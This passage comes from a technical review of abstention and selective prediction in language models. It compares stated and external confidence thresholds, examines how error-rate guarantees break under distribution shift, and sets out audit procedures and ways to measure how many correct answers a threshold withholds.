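| Permission to say "I don't know" | 29.0% | 22.0% | 0.45 |
| External threshold on stated confidence | 56.4% | 32.3% | 0.37 |
| I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 0.34 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | – | 0.40 |

The I-CALM prompt scored worse than always abstaining under the payoffs it announced, as the frontier models had at high penalties. The plain permission line, which contains no numbers, scored highest. Zong and colleagues set the external threshold to match I-CALM's coverage, so the lower risk in that row comes from choosing better questions to answer.

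At the same coverage, I-CALM selected questions to answer better than the external threshold did on two of the three models in the main comparison, and on average. The exception was GPT-5 mini. The permission line was also unreliable. It made Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, answer only 0.2% of questions. In tests of the separate elements, the reward for abstaining had the largest effect, the request for a confidence level prevented indiscriminate abstention, and the principles directed more of the abstentions to likely errors. The last result modestly supports writing a norm into the prompt, provided that something else sets how often the model abstains.

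### Where the studies agree and why they differ

All the studies found that wording can greatly change how often a model abstains. Kumaran and colleagues had the same problem with Gemma that Moon had with small models. With the prompt written for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. They generated 20 paraphrases of the prompt and used the one that made Gemma abstain most often at a threshold of 100%. This helped them study Gemma's confidence, but it makes the Gemma results poor evidence that models follow stated thresholds in general.

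The findings on confidence are also compatible with those on the threshold, because a model can abstain mostly on questions where its confidence is low and still abstain equally often whether the prompt says 50% or 90%. The studies disagree on the effect of changing that number, which altered how often GPT-4o and the frontier models abstained but hardly affected Moon's models.

Model size may explain part of this. In three model families, Moon found that the larger model responded more when the prompt supplied the probability. But on real questions, two models with 32 billion parameters barely changed how often they abstained, while Gemma, with 27 billion, did change under the selected prompt. Moon didn't test any frontier models.

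The test format probably matters too. The DeepMind test was multiple-choice, so the model could see the possible answers. Abstention was a numbered option, and the prompt told the model to estimate its chance of being correct before deciding. The thresholds included 0% and 100%, which a model can treat as "always answer" and "always abstain" without comparing any numbers. Moon used open-ended questions and, in the main comparison, thresholds between 0.5 and 0.9.

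With open questions, someone also has to decide which replies count as abstentions. Under the plain rule, Moon's main grader counted 20.4% of replies as abstentions, but more than a third of these didn't state the abstention in the first sentence. A simple program that looked for phrases such as "I don't know" therefore found almost no abstentions in three of the four model families. Using the program instead of the grader reversed or removed some results on whether the models declined the right questions. Under the "I abstain" format, the abstention rate stayed flat as the threshold changed with both grading methods.

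### Enforcing the threshold outside the model

Moon also tried an external threshold on the same twelve versions. The prompt told the model never to abstain, and a separate query then obtained P(True), the model's probability that its answer was correct. Isotonic regression, fitted on labelled questions from the same set, rescaled this probability, and code withheld the answer unless the rescaled value exceeded t. Each column of the table gives the result for the stated threshold (with the "I abstain" line) first and the external one second. Points are per 100 questions, with the penalty that matches t.

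| t | Coverage: stated, external | Accuracy of answers: stated, external | Points: stated, external |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7%, 46% | 82%, 71% | 5, 18 |
| 0.75 | 9%, 17% | 84%, 82% | 3, 5 |
| 0.9 | 8%, 4% | 81%, 89% | −5, 1 |

With the external threshold, the code ensures that coverage falls as t rises. The gain in points was clear at t = 0.5 but could have been chance at 0.75. At 0.9, changing about three grades per version would have erased it. A perfect selector would have scored about 47 points at every threshold, so both methods missed most of the possible gain.

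When Moon compared equal numbers of answers, selecting questions by the external score was not clearly better than letting the models select them. The external score's advantage at 0.5 therefore seems to come from answering more questions. The small models chose reasonably well which few questions to answer, but didn't adjust how many they answered.

The rescaling was essential, since using raw P(True) at t = 0.75 gave a score of about −40 points per 100 questions. The labels also came from the same mix of questions as the test. The next section covers the case where they don't.

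### Training a model to follow the threshold

Models may ignore stated thresholds only because nobody has trained them to follow one. Moon fine-tuned the released OLMo 3 to answer when the rescaled P(True) exceeded the stated threshold and to say "I don't know" otherwise. The training used 2,276 trivia questions and thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9.

The tuned model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 and none at 0.9, as it had been trained to. At thresholds not used in training, it answered 4% at 0.6 and 1% at 0.75. It answered only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more than at 0.5. It was also sensitive to wording. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question raised coverage at 0.75 from 1% to over 92%. When the prompt gave the rule as a points penalty instead, the model answered 32–42% of questions and did not answer fewer as the penalty grew.

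A second attempt used four thresholds in training. Coverage fell steadily as t rose, from 64% at 0.3 to 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, and the contradictory decisions almost disappeared. But at an unseen threshold, the model's choices matched the external rule for a neighbouring threshold at least as well as the rule for the threshold it was given, and asking for short replies still raised coverage to 93%. Training the model to state better confidence levels also failed. In two of three runs, the trained model gave its confidence as 29% almost every time.

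These experiments are small and use one training method, and other results were better. Qwen2.5-7B, trained in the same way on two thresholds, scored 0.088 per question at a threshold of 0.75, which it had not seen in training, up from −0.054. Moon also cites work by Mohamadi and colleagues in which models each trained for a single penalty did better than an external threshold when that penalty was high. If the penalty will never change, training a model for that penalty may be more promising than teaching one model to apply any threshold it is given.

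### Choosing between a stated and an external threshold

Stating a threshold in the prompt suits a user who can reach the model only through a chat window and wants fewer guesses, but doesn't need a particular error rate. It also suits testing models, its original purpose, though Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely specify a threshold. Evaluators who use it should vary the threshold and the wording separately, and report the score a model would get by always abstaining.

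An operator can also state a threshold in the prompt without trusting the model to follow it. The operator treats each prompt as one possible setting of the system and measures its coverage and selective risk on labelled questions. Learn then Test can certify such a setting. The operator should divide δ among the candidate prompts, because a higher stated threshold may not lower the risk. The certificate covers only the exact prompt tested, so adding even a request for brevity requires a new test.

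An external threshold is the better choice when a contract sets an error ceiling, when different users face different penalties, or when the setting has to change in a predictable way. The prompt should tell the model to answer every question, because the threshold can't be applied to answers the model withholds. This method requires an extra query per answer and a set of labelled questions. For the released OLMo 3 at t = 0.75, it scored worse than always abstaining with 100 labelled questions, but better with 200. At t = 0.9, even 2,540 labels weren't enough, and the external threshold scored slightly below zero.

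## Keeping the threshold valid when the questions change

Moon's external threshold was set using labels from the same mix of questions as the test. Once a system is in use, that mix can change, and its error rate may then exceed the ceiling even though the model and threshold are the same.

Take a medical question service whose operator has checked 1,000 accepted answers. Of these, 900 were about common diseases, and 18 of them were wrong (2%). The other 100 were about rare diseases, and 20 of them were wrong (20%). Selective risk is 3.8%, just low enough for the exact binomial test to certify a 5% ceiling at 95% confidence. Then a patients' organisation starts recommending the service, and rare diseases come to make up half of the accepted answers. The model is as accurate as before on both kinds of question, yet selective risk is now

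0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11%.

The service exceeds the error ceiling once more than one in six accepted answers is about a rare disease. Even when the average error rate was 3.8%, people with rare diseases had a one in five chance of getting a wrong answer.

The relevant mix is the one among accepted answers, which can differ from the mix among questions. If 80% of questions about common diseases clear the threshold but only 40% of those about rare diseases do, rare diseases must make up two thirds of all questions before they make up half of the accepted answers. The threshold therefore softens the effect of a shift toward unfamiliar questions only if the score is lower for them.

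Raising the threshold may not help the weaker group either. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa et al., 2020) found that abstention can widen accuracy gaps between groups and can lower accuracy in some of them. Suppose a classifier recognises waterbirds mainly by the water behind them. It will misclassify many waterbirds photographed on land, and do so with high confidence. A stricter threshold keeps those errors while removing low-confidence answers, some of which are correct.

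### Three kinds of change

The probability of meeting input x with correct answer y can be split in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y).

In the medical example, only the mix of inputs, P(x), changed. Statisticians call this covariate shift. The chance of answering each question correctly stays the same, but some questions become more common.

In label shift, P(y) changes, but the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same. Suppose a scan indicates a disease with 90% probability in a clinic where half of the patients have it. The odds are 9 to 1, and the prior odds were even, so the scan multiplied them by nine. In a clinic where one patient in ten has the disease, the prior odds are 1 to 9, so the same scan brings the odds to even, and the correct probability is 50%. A model trained in the first clinic still outputs 90%.

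Finally, P(y | x) can change on its own, which is called concept shift. For example, a health authority may revise a recommended dose while patients keep asking about it in the same words. A language model that keeps the same weights and cannot look anything up will give the old answer with the same confidence as before. If the selective risk at the threshold was 2% and the revision makes another 6% of the accepted answers wrong, the risk rises to 8% with no change in the confidence scores.

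Unlabelled data cannot reveal a revision to the guideline for judging answers. The score depends only on the question and the model, so if neither changes, the questions, answers and scores have the same distribution before and after the revision. To detect the revision, someone has to check new answers against the new guideline.

### Thresholds carried over to other questions

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020), Kamath, Jia and Liang trained a model on one set of questions and tested it on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar ones. When the model's own probabilities determined which questions it answered, it could answer 48% of them at 80% accuracy. A separate error predictor, trained with some data from another source, raised that to 56% at the same accuracy. Their model is long out of date, but later tests use the same basic design.

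Moon fitted the rescaling of P(True) on one set of trivia questions and used it on the other. The table shows averages for the twelve small models at t = 0.75. The accuracy in the last two rows is calculated from coverage and score.

| Fitted on → used on | Coverage | Accuracy of answers | Points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sets → both sets | 17% | 82% | 5 |
| TriviaQA → PopQA | 29% | about 52% | −26 |
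| PopQA → TriviaQA | 11% | about 89% | 6 |

The threshold was supposed to allow only answers with at least a 75% chance of being correct, but on PopQA nearly half were wrong. Always abstaining would have scored 26 points higher. In the other direction, the threshold was too cautious, which reduced coverage but did not lower the score.

Rescaling doesn't reverse the order of the answers, so the transfer only put the cut-off in the wrong place, and it could have been moved using labels from PopQA. TriviaQA and PopQA differ in topic, difficulty and the popularity of their subjects, so Moon's test can't show which difference mattered. Choosing a prompt with TriviaQA labels was no more dependable, because on PopQA the chosen prompts scored higher than the transferred threshold at t = 0.75 but lower at t = 0.5.

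A threshold can also fail when an engineer edits the prompt, even if the questions stay the same. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* fitted a threshold for Qwen3-4B on ARC-Challenge with a 10% risk target. Under the original prompt, the risk was 7.3%. A prompt that asked for explicit reasoning steps raised it to 20.3%, at 67.4% coverage. Refitting the threshold on answers to the new prompt lowered the risk to 6.7%, but coverage fell to 36.0%. A more formal wording of the original prompt gave a risk of 7.8%, which refitting did not change.

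Goren and colleagues report a milder result for selective abstraction. They fitted thresholds on LongFact's questions from 38 subject areas and applied them to FactScore's biographies. The trade-off was worse than on LongFact, but the risk stayed broadly in line with the targets, especially the low ones. But they report these results only in a chart averaged over five models, which could hide a model that exceeded its target if others stayed below theirs. Their guarantee assumes exchangeable claims, so it doesn't cover the transfer.

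### Nine changed tasks

Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran a more detailed test in *SHIFT-JEV*, using models that choose from a list of options, as a program does when it routes a customer's message. They fine-tuned two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, on four familiar tasks. They set the thresholds on those tasks and on two further datasets that stood in for unknown changes, mostly using Learn then Test with a 10% target and 90% confidence.

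The tests covered nine tasks: three with new subject areas, two with changed label frequencies, one in which half of the requests fitted none of the named options, and three with harmless edits to the option lists. Each task had three training runs, which makes 27 tests per rule and model. Coverage and risk in the table are averages over the nine tasks.

| Score and threshold rule | 0.6B: coverage, risk, tests above 10% | 4B: coverage, risk, tests above 10% |
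|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 43.4%, 16.0%, 15 | 55.5%, 7.7%, 5 |
| Learned uncertainty score | 37.9%, 6.4%, 5 | 55.8%, 4.8%, 3 |
| Conformal prediction sets | 53.6%, 24.5%, 14 | 73.8%, 12.1%, 9 |
| Full SHIFT-JEV | 33.3%, 5.2%, 4 | 60.1%, 6.2%, 6 |

The learned score predicts errors from the spread of the probabilities, the largest probability, the margin and the number of options. The number of options probably helps because a maximum probability of 0.6 means something different with 4 options than with 77. Prediction sets did badly because they control how often a set of options contains the right one, not selective risk. The full method adds more signals to the score and applies a separate threshold, meant to be stricter, to unfamiliar inputs. The separate threshold made almost no difference, usually because it wasn't actually stricter.

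The average risks are misleadingly low because a task on which the system abstains entirely counts as 0%. In a separate test, both models received a stream of familiar questions that switched to one of the new tasks. With the learned score, neither model answered any of the requests to a bank, which had 77 possible labels, or any of the financial news items, which had 20. On MMLU's school and professional questions, the larger model answered 66.5% and got 16.0% of those wrong, well above the average risk of 4.8%.

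Abstaining was the right choice for the smaller model on the bank and news tasks. Even its most confident 5% of decisions were wrong 30–60% of the time, so no threshold on its confidence score could have given useful coverage at a 10% error target. Before fine-tuning, its accuracy had dropped from 73.3% on familiar tasks to 18.4% on the bank requests, and its confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 47 percentage points on average.

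In a tenth test, Saeed and colleagues deleted the correct option, so every remaining option was wrong. The full method still answered about 60% of these questions with either model. With the larger model, the abstention rate ranged from 14% to 72% across training runs. This test comes close to changing only which answers are correct, because the question text stayed the same and only the list of options revealed the problem. The monitor that compared question texts with familiar ones did not detect the change.

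### What an alarm can and cannot detect

A monitor can catch many changes in the inputs without labels. Saeed and colleagues simulated streams of 200 familiar questions followed by 200 changed ones. One of their detectors measured how far each question was from known questions and kept a running total of the unusual distances. It raised an alarm in 97–98% of the streams that moved to a new subject or to requests that fit none of the available options, usually within about a dozen questions of the change.

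When only the label frequencies changed, detectors based on confidence or distance raised an alarm in at most 1% of streams, because each question still resembled the usual ones and the model's confidence stayed the same. A test that compared the frequencies of the model's predicted labels with their usual values detected the change in 95% of these streams for the smaller model and 99% for the larger, after about 36 questions. It also raised false alarms in 6% and 10% of unchanged streams, respectively, compared with an intended 5%.

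An alarm doesn't measure how much harm a shift does. With the most uneven label frequencies, the larger model's selective risk was 8.6%, still below the target. The MMLU questions were easy to detect, but switching to SHIFT-JEV's stricter threshold after an alarm still left many streams above 10% risk. Their share fell from 98% to 44% for the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger. On the requests outside the options, the stricter threshold reduced the smaller model's coverage from 14.0% to 4.6% but raised its risk from 7.2% to 8.6%, because the answers it withheld were safer on average than those it kept.

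### Reweighting the old labels

If only the mix of inputs has changed, the old labels are still correct and merely occur in the wrong proportions. The operator can weight each labelled example by how much more common its kind has become:

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

weighted risk = Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where both sums run over the accepted examples and eᵢ is 1 for an error. In the medical example, common diseases went from 90% to 50% of the accepted answers, a weight of 5/9, and rare ones from 10% to 50%, a weight of 5. The 18 common errors then count as 10 and the 20 rare ones as 100, out of a total weight of 1,000. That gives 11%, without a single new label.

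The estimate is noisier than one from 1,000 equally weighted labels because 100 answers carry half the weight. A common measure of the effective number of labels, (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ², gives 360. The exact binomial bound doesn't apply to weighted errors, so a certificate would need a different bound.

Correcting for label shift requires a weight for each label, and Saeed and colleagues cite a method that estimates these weights from predictions alone. Suppose a model predicts "disease" for 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. If p is the share of patients who are ill, the model predicts "disease" for a share 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) of all patients. When that share rises from 18% to 50%, p must have risen from 10% to 50%. This works only if ill and healthy patients each still look like their counterparts in the fitting set. If a new scanner makes healthy lungs look diseased, the formula will overestimate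 p.

Neither kind of weighting can supply examples that the fitting set lacks. If the set contains no questions about a disease, reweighting cannot estimate how often the model is wrong about that disease. Reweighting also fails when the correct answers change, because the old labels are then wrong.

### Fitting on several sources

An operator who doesn't know what the new questions will be can fit the threshold on questions from several sources. If the sources are pooled, the threshold is reliable only for the mixture in the pool. A more cautious rule is to fit a threshold to each source and use the strictest. If the risk is below the target, say 5%, on every source, it is also below the target on any mixture of them, because the mixture's risk is an average of the sources' risks. This assumes that new questions will resemble some mixture of the sources.

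Saeed and colleagues compared these rules with the SHIFT-JEV score. On the larger model, 3 of 27 tests exceeded the 10% target when the threshold was fitted on the pool, and 6 did when it was fitted on the familiar tasks alone. Using the stricter of the thresholds from the familiar and the stand-in data left 2 tests above the target, but coverage fell from 60.1% to 52.7%. On the smaller model, the counts were 8, 4 and 3 in the same order, so pooling was the worst choice there. The researchers noticed the strict rule's advantage only after the tests and ask for it to be confirmed.

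### A threshold for each group

If the operator can tell which group a question belongs to, each group can have its own threshold. The target then holds under any mix of groups, whether 90–10 or 50–50, as long as the error rates within each group stay the same.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* tested this by dividing ARC-Challenge into easy, medium and hard questions. The fitting set contained equal numbers of each, but half of the test questions were hard and 17% were easy. The table gives the average risk and the share of 500 trials in which the risk exceeded the 10% target.

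| Model | One threshold for all: risk, trials above 10% | One per group: risk, trials above 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 9.9%, 47% | 3.4%, 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.6%, 32% | 3.2%, 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 5.1%, 15% | 4.7%, 11% |

The new mix explains only part of this failure, because the single threshold exceeded the target in 9–11% of trials even when the mix stayed the same, more than the 5% allowed by δ. The paper attributes this to a loose bound on a small fitting set, but a loose bound would make breaches rarer. A more likely cause is the search over 100 candidate thresholds without any correction, along with chance variation in the test set.

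The groups also came from the model's own confidence score, so having more hard questions necessarily meant having more low-scoring ones. The paper therefore repeated the test with groups based on another model's score. The single threshold then exceeded the target in 31–39% of trials and the separate ones in 2–7%, which is better evidence for separate thresholds than the first test.

The full method arranges the groups in a tree, with all questions at the top and narrower groups below. It divides δ among the groups to certify all of them together. It tests a question against the threshold of its narrowest certified group first and, if the question fails, against the broader group's threshold. The method fits that broader threshold only to the questions that fail the narrower groups' thresholds, because those are harder than the group as a whole.

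With an unchanged mix, this removed all breaches for Qwen and Llama, but coverage fell from 84.9% to 47.8% for Qwen and from 69.5% to 47.5% for Llama. Their selective risks were 1.8% and 2.0%, well below the 10% target, so the systems could have answered many more questions. Dividing δ caused part of the loss. Without it, Qwen still had no breaches and its coverage was 58.4%. For Gemma, whose scores were poor, coverage fell from 29.4% to 8.4%.

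Certifying a threshold is harder for small groups because each group needs enough accepted answers of its own. With a 10% error target and δ of 5% split evenly among five groups, each group needs at least 44 accepted answers, even if all of them are correct. A threshold that meets the target for a group can also miss it for a subgroup. For example, the average error rate across patients with rare diseases may be within the target, while patients with one particular disease may still get mostly wrong answers.

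### Adjusting after every answer

Where the correct answer soon becomes known, as with a forecast for the next day, the system can adjust its threshold continually. After each answer it sets

θ_new = θ + η · (E − r*),

where E is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, and η is the size of the step. With r* = 5% and η = 0.01, an error raises the threshold by 0.0095 and a correct answer lowers it by 0.0005, so 19 correct answers offset one error.

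This rule needs no assumption about the questions. Summing the changes over n answers shows that

number of errors − r* · n = (θ_last − θ_first) / η.

If scores never exceed 1, the threshold can't go much above 1 either, because it rises only after the system answers. If the threshold starts at 0.9, the right side is at most 10.95. The system can therefore make at most 60 errors in 1,000 answers, against a budget of 50, even if the correct answers change halfway through.

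The guarantee applies to the running total, so it allows a burst of errors if enough easy questions surround it. The rule also requires feedback on whether each answer was correct before it is applied to the next one. If the threshold rises above every score the model produces, the system stops answering, gets no more feedback and resumes only if someone lowers the threshold.

### A monthly audit

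Most operators can check only a few answers, because each check requires an expert. They can still monitor whether risk has exceeded the ceiling by checking a small random sample. If the ceiling is 5%, the following routine will usually detect a rise to 10%.

1. Through the month, draw 200 answers at random from those the system gives. An expert grades each one against current sources, without seeing its score.
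2. Start with the number 1. Multiply it by 2 for every wrong answer and by 0.947 (which is 0.90/0.95) for every correct one.
3. If the number reaches 20, stop automatic answers, or switch to a stricter threshold with a valid certificate of its own, and refit.
4. If the month ends first, begin again at 1.

The running number is the probability of the results at 10% risk divided by their probability at 5% risk. If the true risk stays at or below 5% all month, the number has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the operator can check it after every graded answer without raising the false alarm rate above 5%. The rule stops the system when the number reaches 20, which happens at 8 errors in 50 answers, 12 in 100, 15 in 150 or 19 in 200.

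In the medical example, the routine raises a false alarm in fewer than 1% of months while the risk is 3.8%. When the risk is 11%, it raises an alarm within the month's 200 graded answers roughly 85% of the time, but the alarm can still come late. If the service gives 10,000 answers a month and the alarm comes after 100 graded ones, patients have already received about 5,000 answers. About 550 of those are wrong, compared with the 250 the ceiling would have allowed.

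A month without an alarm doesn't prove that the system's risk stayed within its ceiling. Certifying again, at 95% confidence, that the risk is at most 5% requires no more than four errors in the 200 answers. A service with a true risk of 3.8% would have that few errors in only about one month in eight. Combining several months gives more labels but assumes that nothing changed between them, which is what the audit is supposed to check.

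While rare diseases make up a tenth of all answers, the sample of 200 contains only about 20 on them. The operator should therefore draw a second sample of at least 59 answers from that group, the minimum needed to certify a 5% ceiling on the error rate. If the group's error rate were 20%, the same stopping rule would reach 20 after about 35 of these answers on average, which would have exposed the problem before the patients' organisation recommended the service.

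### Refitting after an alarm

Choosing a new threshold requires labeled answers to questions asked after the change. The audited answers can be some of these, but they all scored above the old threshold. If the new threshold might be lower, the expert also has to grade a sample of withheld answers.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* set a 10% target and measured how coverage grows with the number of new labels when Llama-3.1-8B moves from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to ARC-Challenge.

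| Labels used | 25 new | 50 new | 100 new | 250 new | 500 new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New labels only | 0% | 27.7% | 55.9% | 68.2% | 70.4% |
| Old and new labels together | 32.7% | 33.7% | 35.8% | 38.6% | 41.7% |

The old threshold alone gave about 29% coverage, and reweighting the old labels gave 38%. Old labels therefore helped only when there were very few new ones. With 100 new labels, the harder MMLU-Pro questions were already lowering coverage. The paper reports no error rates for this comparison, so it doesn't show whether the coverage at 25 labels was safe. In the same test, the other two models answered no questions under the old threshold.

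A few hundred labels seem to be a sensible minimum for a 10% risk target. Saeed and colleagues used only 160 per task when they refitted thresholds after further training on each new task. Refitting worked well on the requests outside the options, where the larger model reached 67.0% coverage at 3.5% risk. But on financial news, the same model answered only 7.3% of questions, about 22 of 300, and got 27% of those wrong. The smaller model exceeded the target even on the familiar tasks, with 11.6% risk.

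Grading mistakes also reduce coverage. In the ARC-Challenge tests, flipping 5% of the fitting labels at random cut Qwen's coverage from 84.9% to 56.6%, and flipping 10% cut it to 8.5%. A grader who still relies on the old guideline instead makes the threshold too loose by marking outdated answers as correct.

The operator also has to divide δ among the year's refits. If twelve independent refits each use δ = 5%, the chance of at least one false certificate can be as high as 46%.

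### What remains of a certainty claim

Without exchangeability, even a system's cautious claim that an answer is "99% likely" is no longer certain. The system is in the same position as Beddor's shopper once she wonders whether the store closed early. Anyone who knows that health authorities revise their guidelines has to consider that this one may have changed, and high scores can't rule that out because they would be just as high after a revision.

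An audit's result applies only to the period it covers. If four of September's 200 graded answers were wrong, the operator can say with 95% confidence that at most 5% of all September's answers were wrong. How well this predicts October's error rate depends on the subject. The birthplaces of dead scientists rarely change, so the main risk there is a new mix of questions, which monitoring and separate thresholds can partly control. For drug doses or tax rates, the operator also needs to know whether the rules have changed since the last audit.

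## Measuring how many good answers the threshold withholds

An audit of the answers users receive can catch a system that answers too often, but it can't show when a system withholds good answers. Critics of the certainty norm object that it would silence people who know the answer. A selective predictor's threshold can have a similar effect, and an operator can measure it by grading the withheld answers and counting the good ones.

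### Four possible outcomes

Suppose a model would answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. The target risk is 5%, and the threshold in use lets 400 answers through.

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | 392 | 8 | 400 |
| Withheld | 308 | 292 | 600 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

Coverage is 40% and selective risk is 2%. Neither figure uses the second row, which shows that about half of the abstentions blocked a correct answer. The measure of that loss is

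share of correct answers withheld = correct answers withheld / all correct answers,

here 308/700, or 44%. The system also withheld 292 of its 300 wrong answers, or 97%. That second figure says little by itself, since a system that never answers withholds 100% of its errors.

### Grading answers nobody saw

When code outside the model applies the threshold, the model has already produced a candidate answer, and the operator only has to store it. Suppose a service receives 10,000 questions a month, in the proportions above. An expert grades a random 200 of the 6,000 withheld answers and finds 103 correct, which suggests that about 3,090 of the 6,000 are correct. The service gave 3,920 correct answers, so the estimated share of correct answers withheld is again 44%, with a 95% margin of roughly three percentage points. The expert should not know which answers the system withheld. If the operator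 is considering loosening the threshold, it helps to grade extra answers from just below it, since loosening would release those answers.

When a model abstains on its own, it leaves no answer to grade. Moon therefore asked each question again with a prompt that told the model never to abstain, and graded the reply. At equal coverage, the models' own abstentions withheld 6.8 more correct answers per hundred than a threshold on P(True) did. The forced reply may differ from what the model would have said if it had not abstained, and two other ways of handling changed answers gave differences of 1.3 and 14.8.

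An outside evaluator may not be able to see the withheld answers. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (2023) treats them as missing data and estimates the score the classifier would have had if it had not abstained. A supplier could help the evaluator estimate that score by releasing a random one in twenty of the answers below the threshold. The evaluator would then count each released answer twenty times.

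### The least abstention a target requires

Some of the 600 abstentions were unavoidable. Let μ be the error rate when the model answers everything, c the coverage and r* the target risk. The errors among the answers given make up at most r*c of all questions. The withheld answers make up 1 − c of all questions, so even if all of them are wrong,

μ ≤ r*c + (1 − c).

Solving for the abstention rate gives

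1 − c ≥ (μ − r*) / (1 − r*).

A system that would get 30% of all questions wrong has to abstain on at least 0.25/0.95 = 26.3% of all questions to meet a target of 5% errors among the questions it answers. With a perfect ranking, it would withhold about 263 wrong answers per 1,000 questions and give all 700 correct answers along with the remaining 37 or so errors.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, proves this bound and extends it to losses that give partial credit. Even a system that ranks its answers perfectly may then have to withhold more than the minimum. For example, if losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the target is 0.25, the formula gives a minimum of 33%, but the system has to withhold the worst 50% of its answers to bring the average loss on the rest down to 0.25.

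The minimum depends only on the model's error rate and the target, so a more accurate model can lower it but a better confidence score can't. Kotte calculated the minimum at a 10% target for several sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from 2024.

| Task | 3B | 7B | 14B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (questions typed into Google) | 82.2% | 78.9% | 72.2% | 66.7% |
| TriviaQA | 50.0% | 38.9% | 26.7% | 18.9% |
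| CoNLL (finding names in news text) | 35.6% | 25.6% | 17.8% | 15.6% |
| MMLU, humanities | 27.8% | 21.1% | 13.3% | 7.8% |

Current models make fewer errors, so their minimums should be lower. The first two rows are probably too high even for the models in the table, because Kotte graded those answers by exact match, which counts correct rewordings as errors.

The minimum is also an estimate, because μ comes from a sample. With 1,000 graded answers, Hoeffding's inequality allows the true error rate to be as much as 3.9 points below the observed 30% at 95% confidence, so the minimum in the example could be as low as 22.2%. The calculation is still worth doing before fitting a threshold. If a user needs 80% coverage and 5% risk from this model, no threshold or score will provide both.

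The minimum also explains some failures after the questions change. In 16 tests with a 10% error target, Kotte applied thresholds chosen on one dataset to another, and 14 of the tests exceeded the target. The models' error rates on the new questions were 40% or more, so meeting the target required abstaining on at least a third of those questions. A monitor that received labels for both given and withheld answers met the target in all 16 tests. Kotte proves that labels for given answers alone can't guarantee this when the questions can change arbitrarily, because the system would have to risk an answer to find out whether answering was safe.

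### Where the other abstentions come from

The example system abstains on 60% of questions, 33.7 percentage points more than the minimum. To find out why, the operator can grade all 1,000 answers and compare the current threshold with two looser ones. Suppose these are the results.

| Setting | Abstention | Wrong answers given | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect ranking | 26.3% | 37 | 0 |
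| Loosest threshold with 5% observed risk | 44% | 28 | 168 |
| Loosest threshold that passes certification | 52% | 14 | 234 |
| Threshold in use | 60% | 8 | 308 |

Imperfect ranking accounts for 17.7 points. A better score might recover some of them, but others may come from errors that no score could predict. The allowance for sampling error accounts for another 8 points, and more labels would reduce it. The last 8 points come from setting the threshold stricter than the target requires. Loosening it to the certified threshold would release 74 correct answers and 6 wrong ones while keeping the system's guarantee.

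Kotte's results show how far a system can end up from the minimum. No combination in the table of Qwen models could be certified at 10%, so a system that required a certificate would have answered nothing, even though the minimum for the largest model on the humanities questions was only 7.8%. Kotte tested that model only with scores based on token probabilities. On these questions, such scores had an average AUROC of about 0.54 across the smaller models, which is close to random ordering.

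### How strict thresholds hide the loss

A benchmark score can make this loss look negligible. The two scoring schemes described earlier, one that pays t for an abstention and one that subtracts t/(1 − t) for an error, always agree on which of two systems is better at a given t. But the differences between systems are not the same size, because

reward score − t = (1 − t) × penalty score.

Suppose a model would get half of the questions right. Perfect selection gives exactly those answers.

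| t | Abstaining earns t: always abstain, always answer, perfect selection | Errors are penalised: always abstain, always answer, perfect selection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.75 | 0, 0, 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.90, 0.50, 0.95 | 0, −4, 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.99, 0.50, 0.995 | 0, −49, 0.5 |

When abstaining earns t, perfect selection beats always abstaining by 0.25 at t = 0.5, by 0.05 at 0.9 and by 0.005 at 0.99. At t = 0.99, withholding every correct answer therefore barely lowers the score. When wrong answers are penalized instead, the difference is 0.5 at every t.

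The reward scale can also make a poor result look respectable. In the SimpleQA experiment, Gemini 3 Pro scored −1.50 at a penalty of 9, which becomes 0.75 on a scale where abstaining earns 0.9. Always abstaining would therefore have scored higher.

The choice of scale can even reverse a comparison when an evaluator averages over thresholds. Suppose a system selects perfectly at t = 0.5, but at t = 0.99 it answers one question in a hundred and gets it wrong. Averaged over the two thresholds, it scores 0.12 above always abstaining on the reward scale but 0.245 below it on the penalty scale. The effect is milder in Moon's data. Between t = 0.75 and t = 0.9, the external threshold's advantage over the stated one rose from 0.004 to 0.006 on the reward scale, but from 0.016 to 0.063 on the penalty scale.

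Evaluators should therefore report both scales for each threshold, along with the scores for always abstaining and always answering. The same table should include the share of correct answers withheld, because a system can score about the same as always abstaining either by rarely answering or by making errors that cancel out its correct answers.

### Correct answers lost to prompts and training

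When forced to answer every question, Moon's twelve small models got about 47% right. At t = 0.5, the prompt that offered "I abstain" as a reply withheld roughly 87% of those correct answers, while the external threshold withheld about a third. At t = 0.9, the prompt withheld about 86% and the external threshold about 92%. Withholding fewer correct answers does not always give a higher score. The external threshold scored higher at t = 0.9 because it let through only about 0.4 errors per hundred questions, compared with 1.5 for the prompt.

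Training can make a model withhold answers that the threshold should allow. When Moon trained OLMo 3 on two stated thresholds and tested it at t = 0.75, the model withheld 94–95% of the correct answers whose rescaled P(True) was above 0.75.

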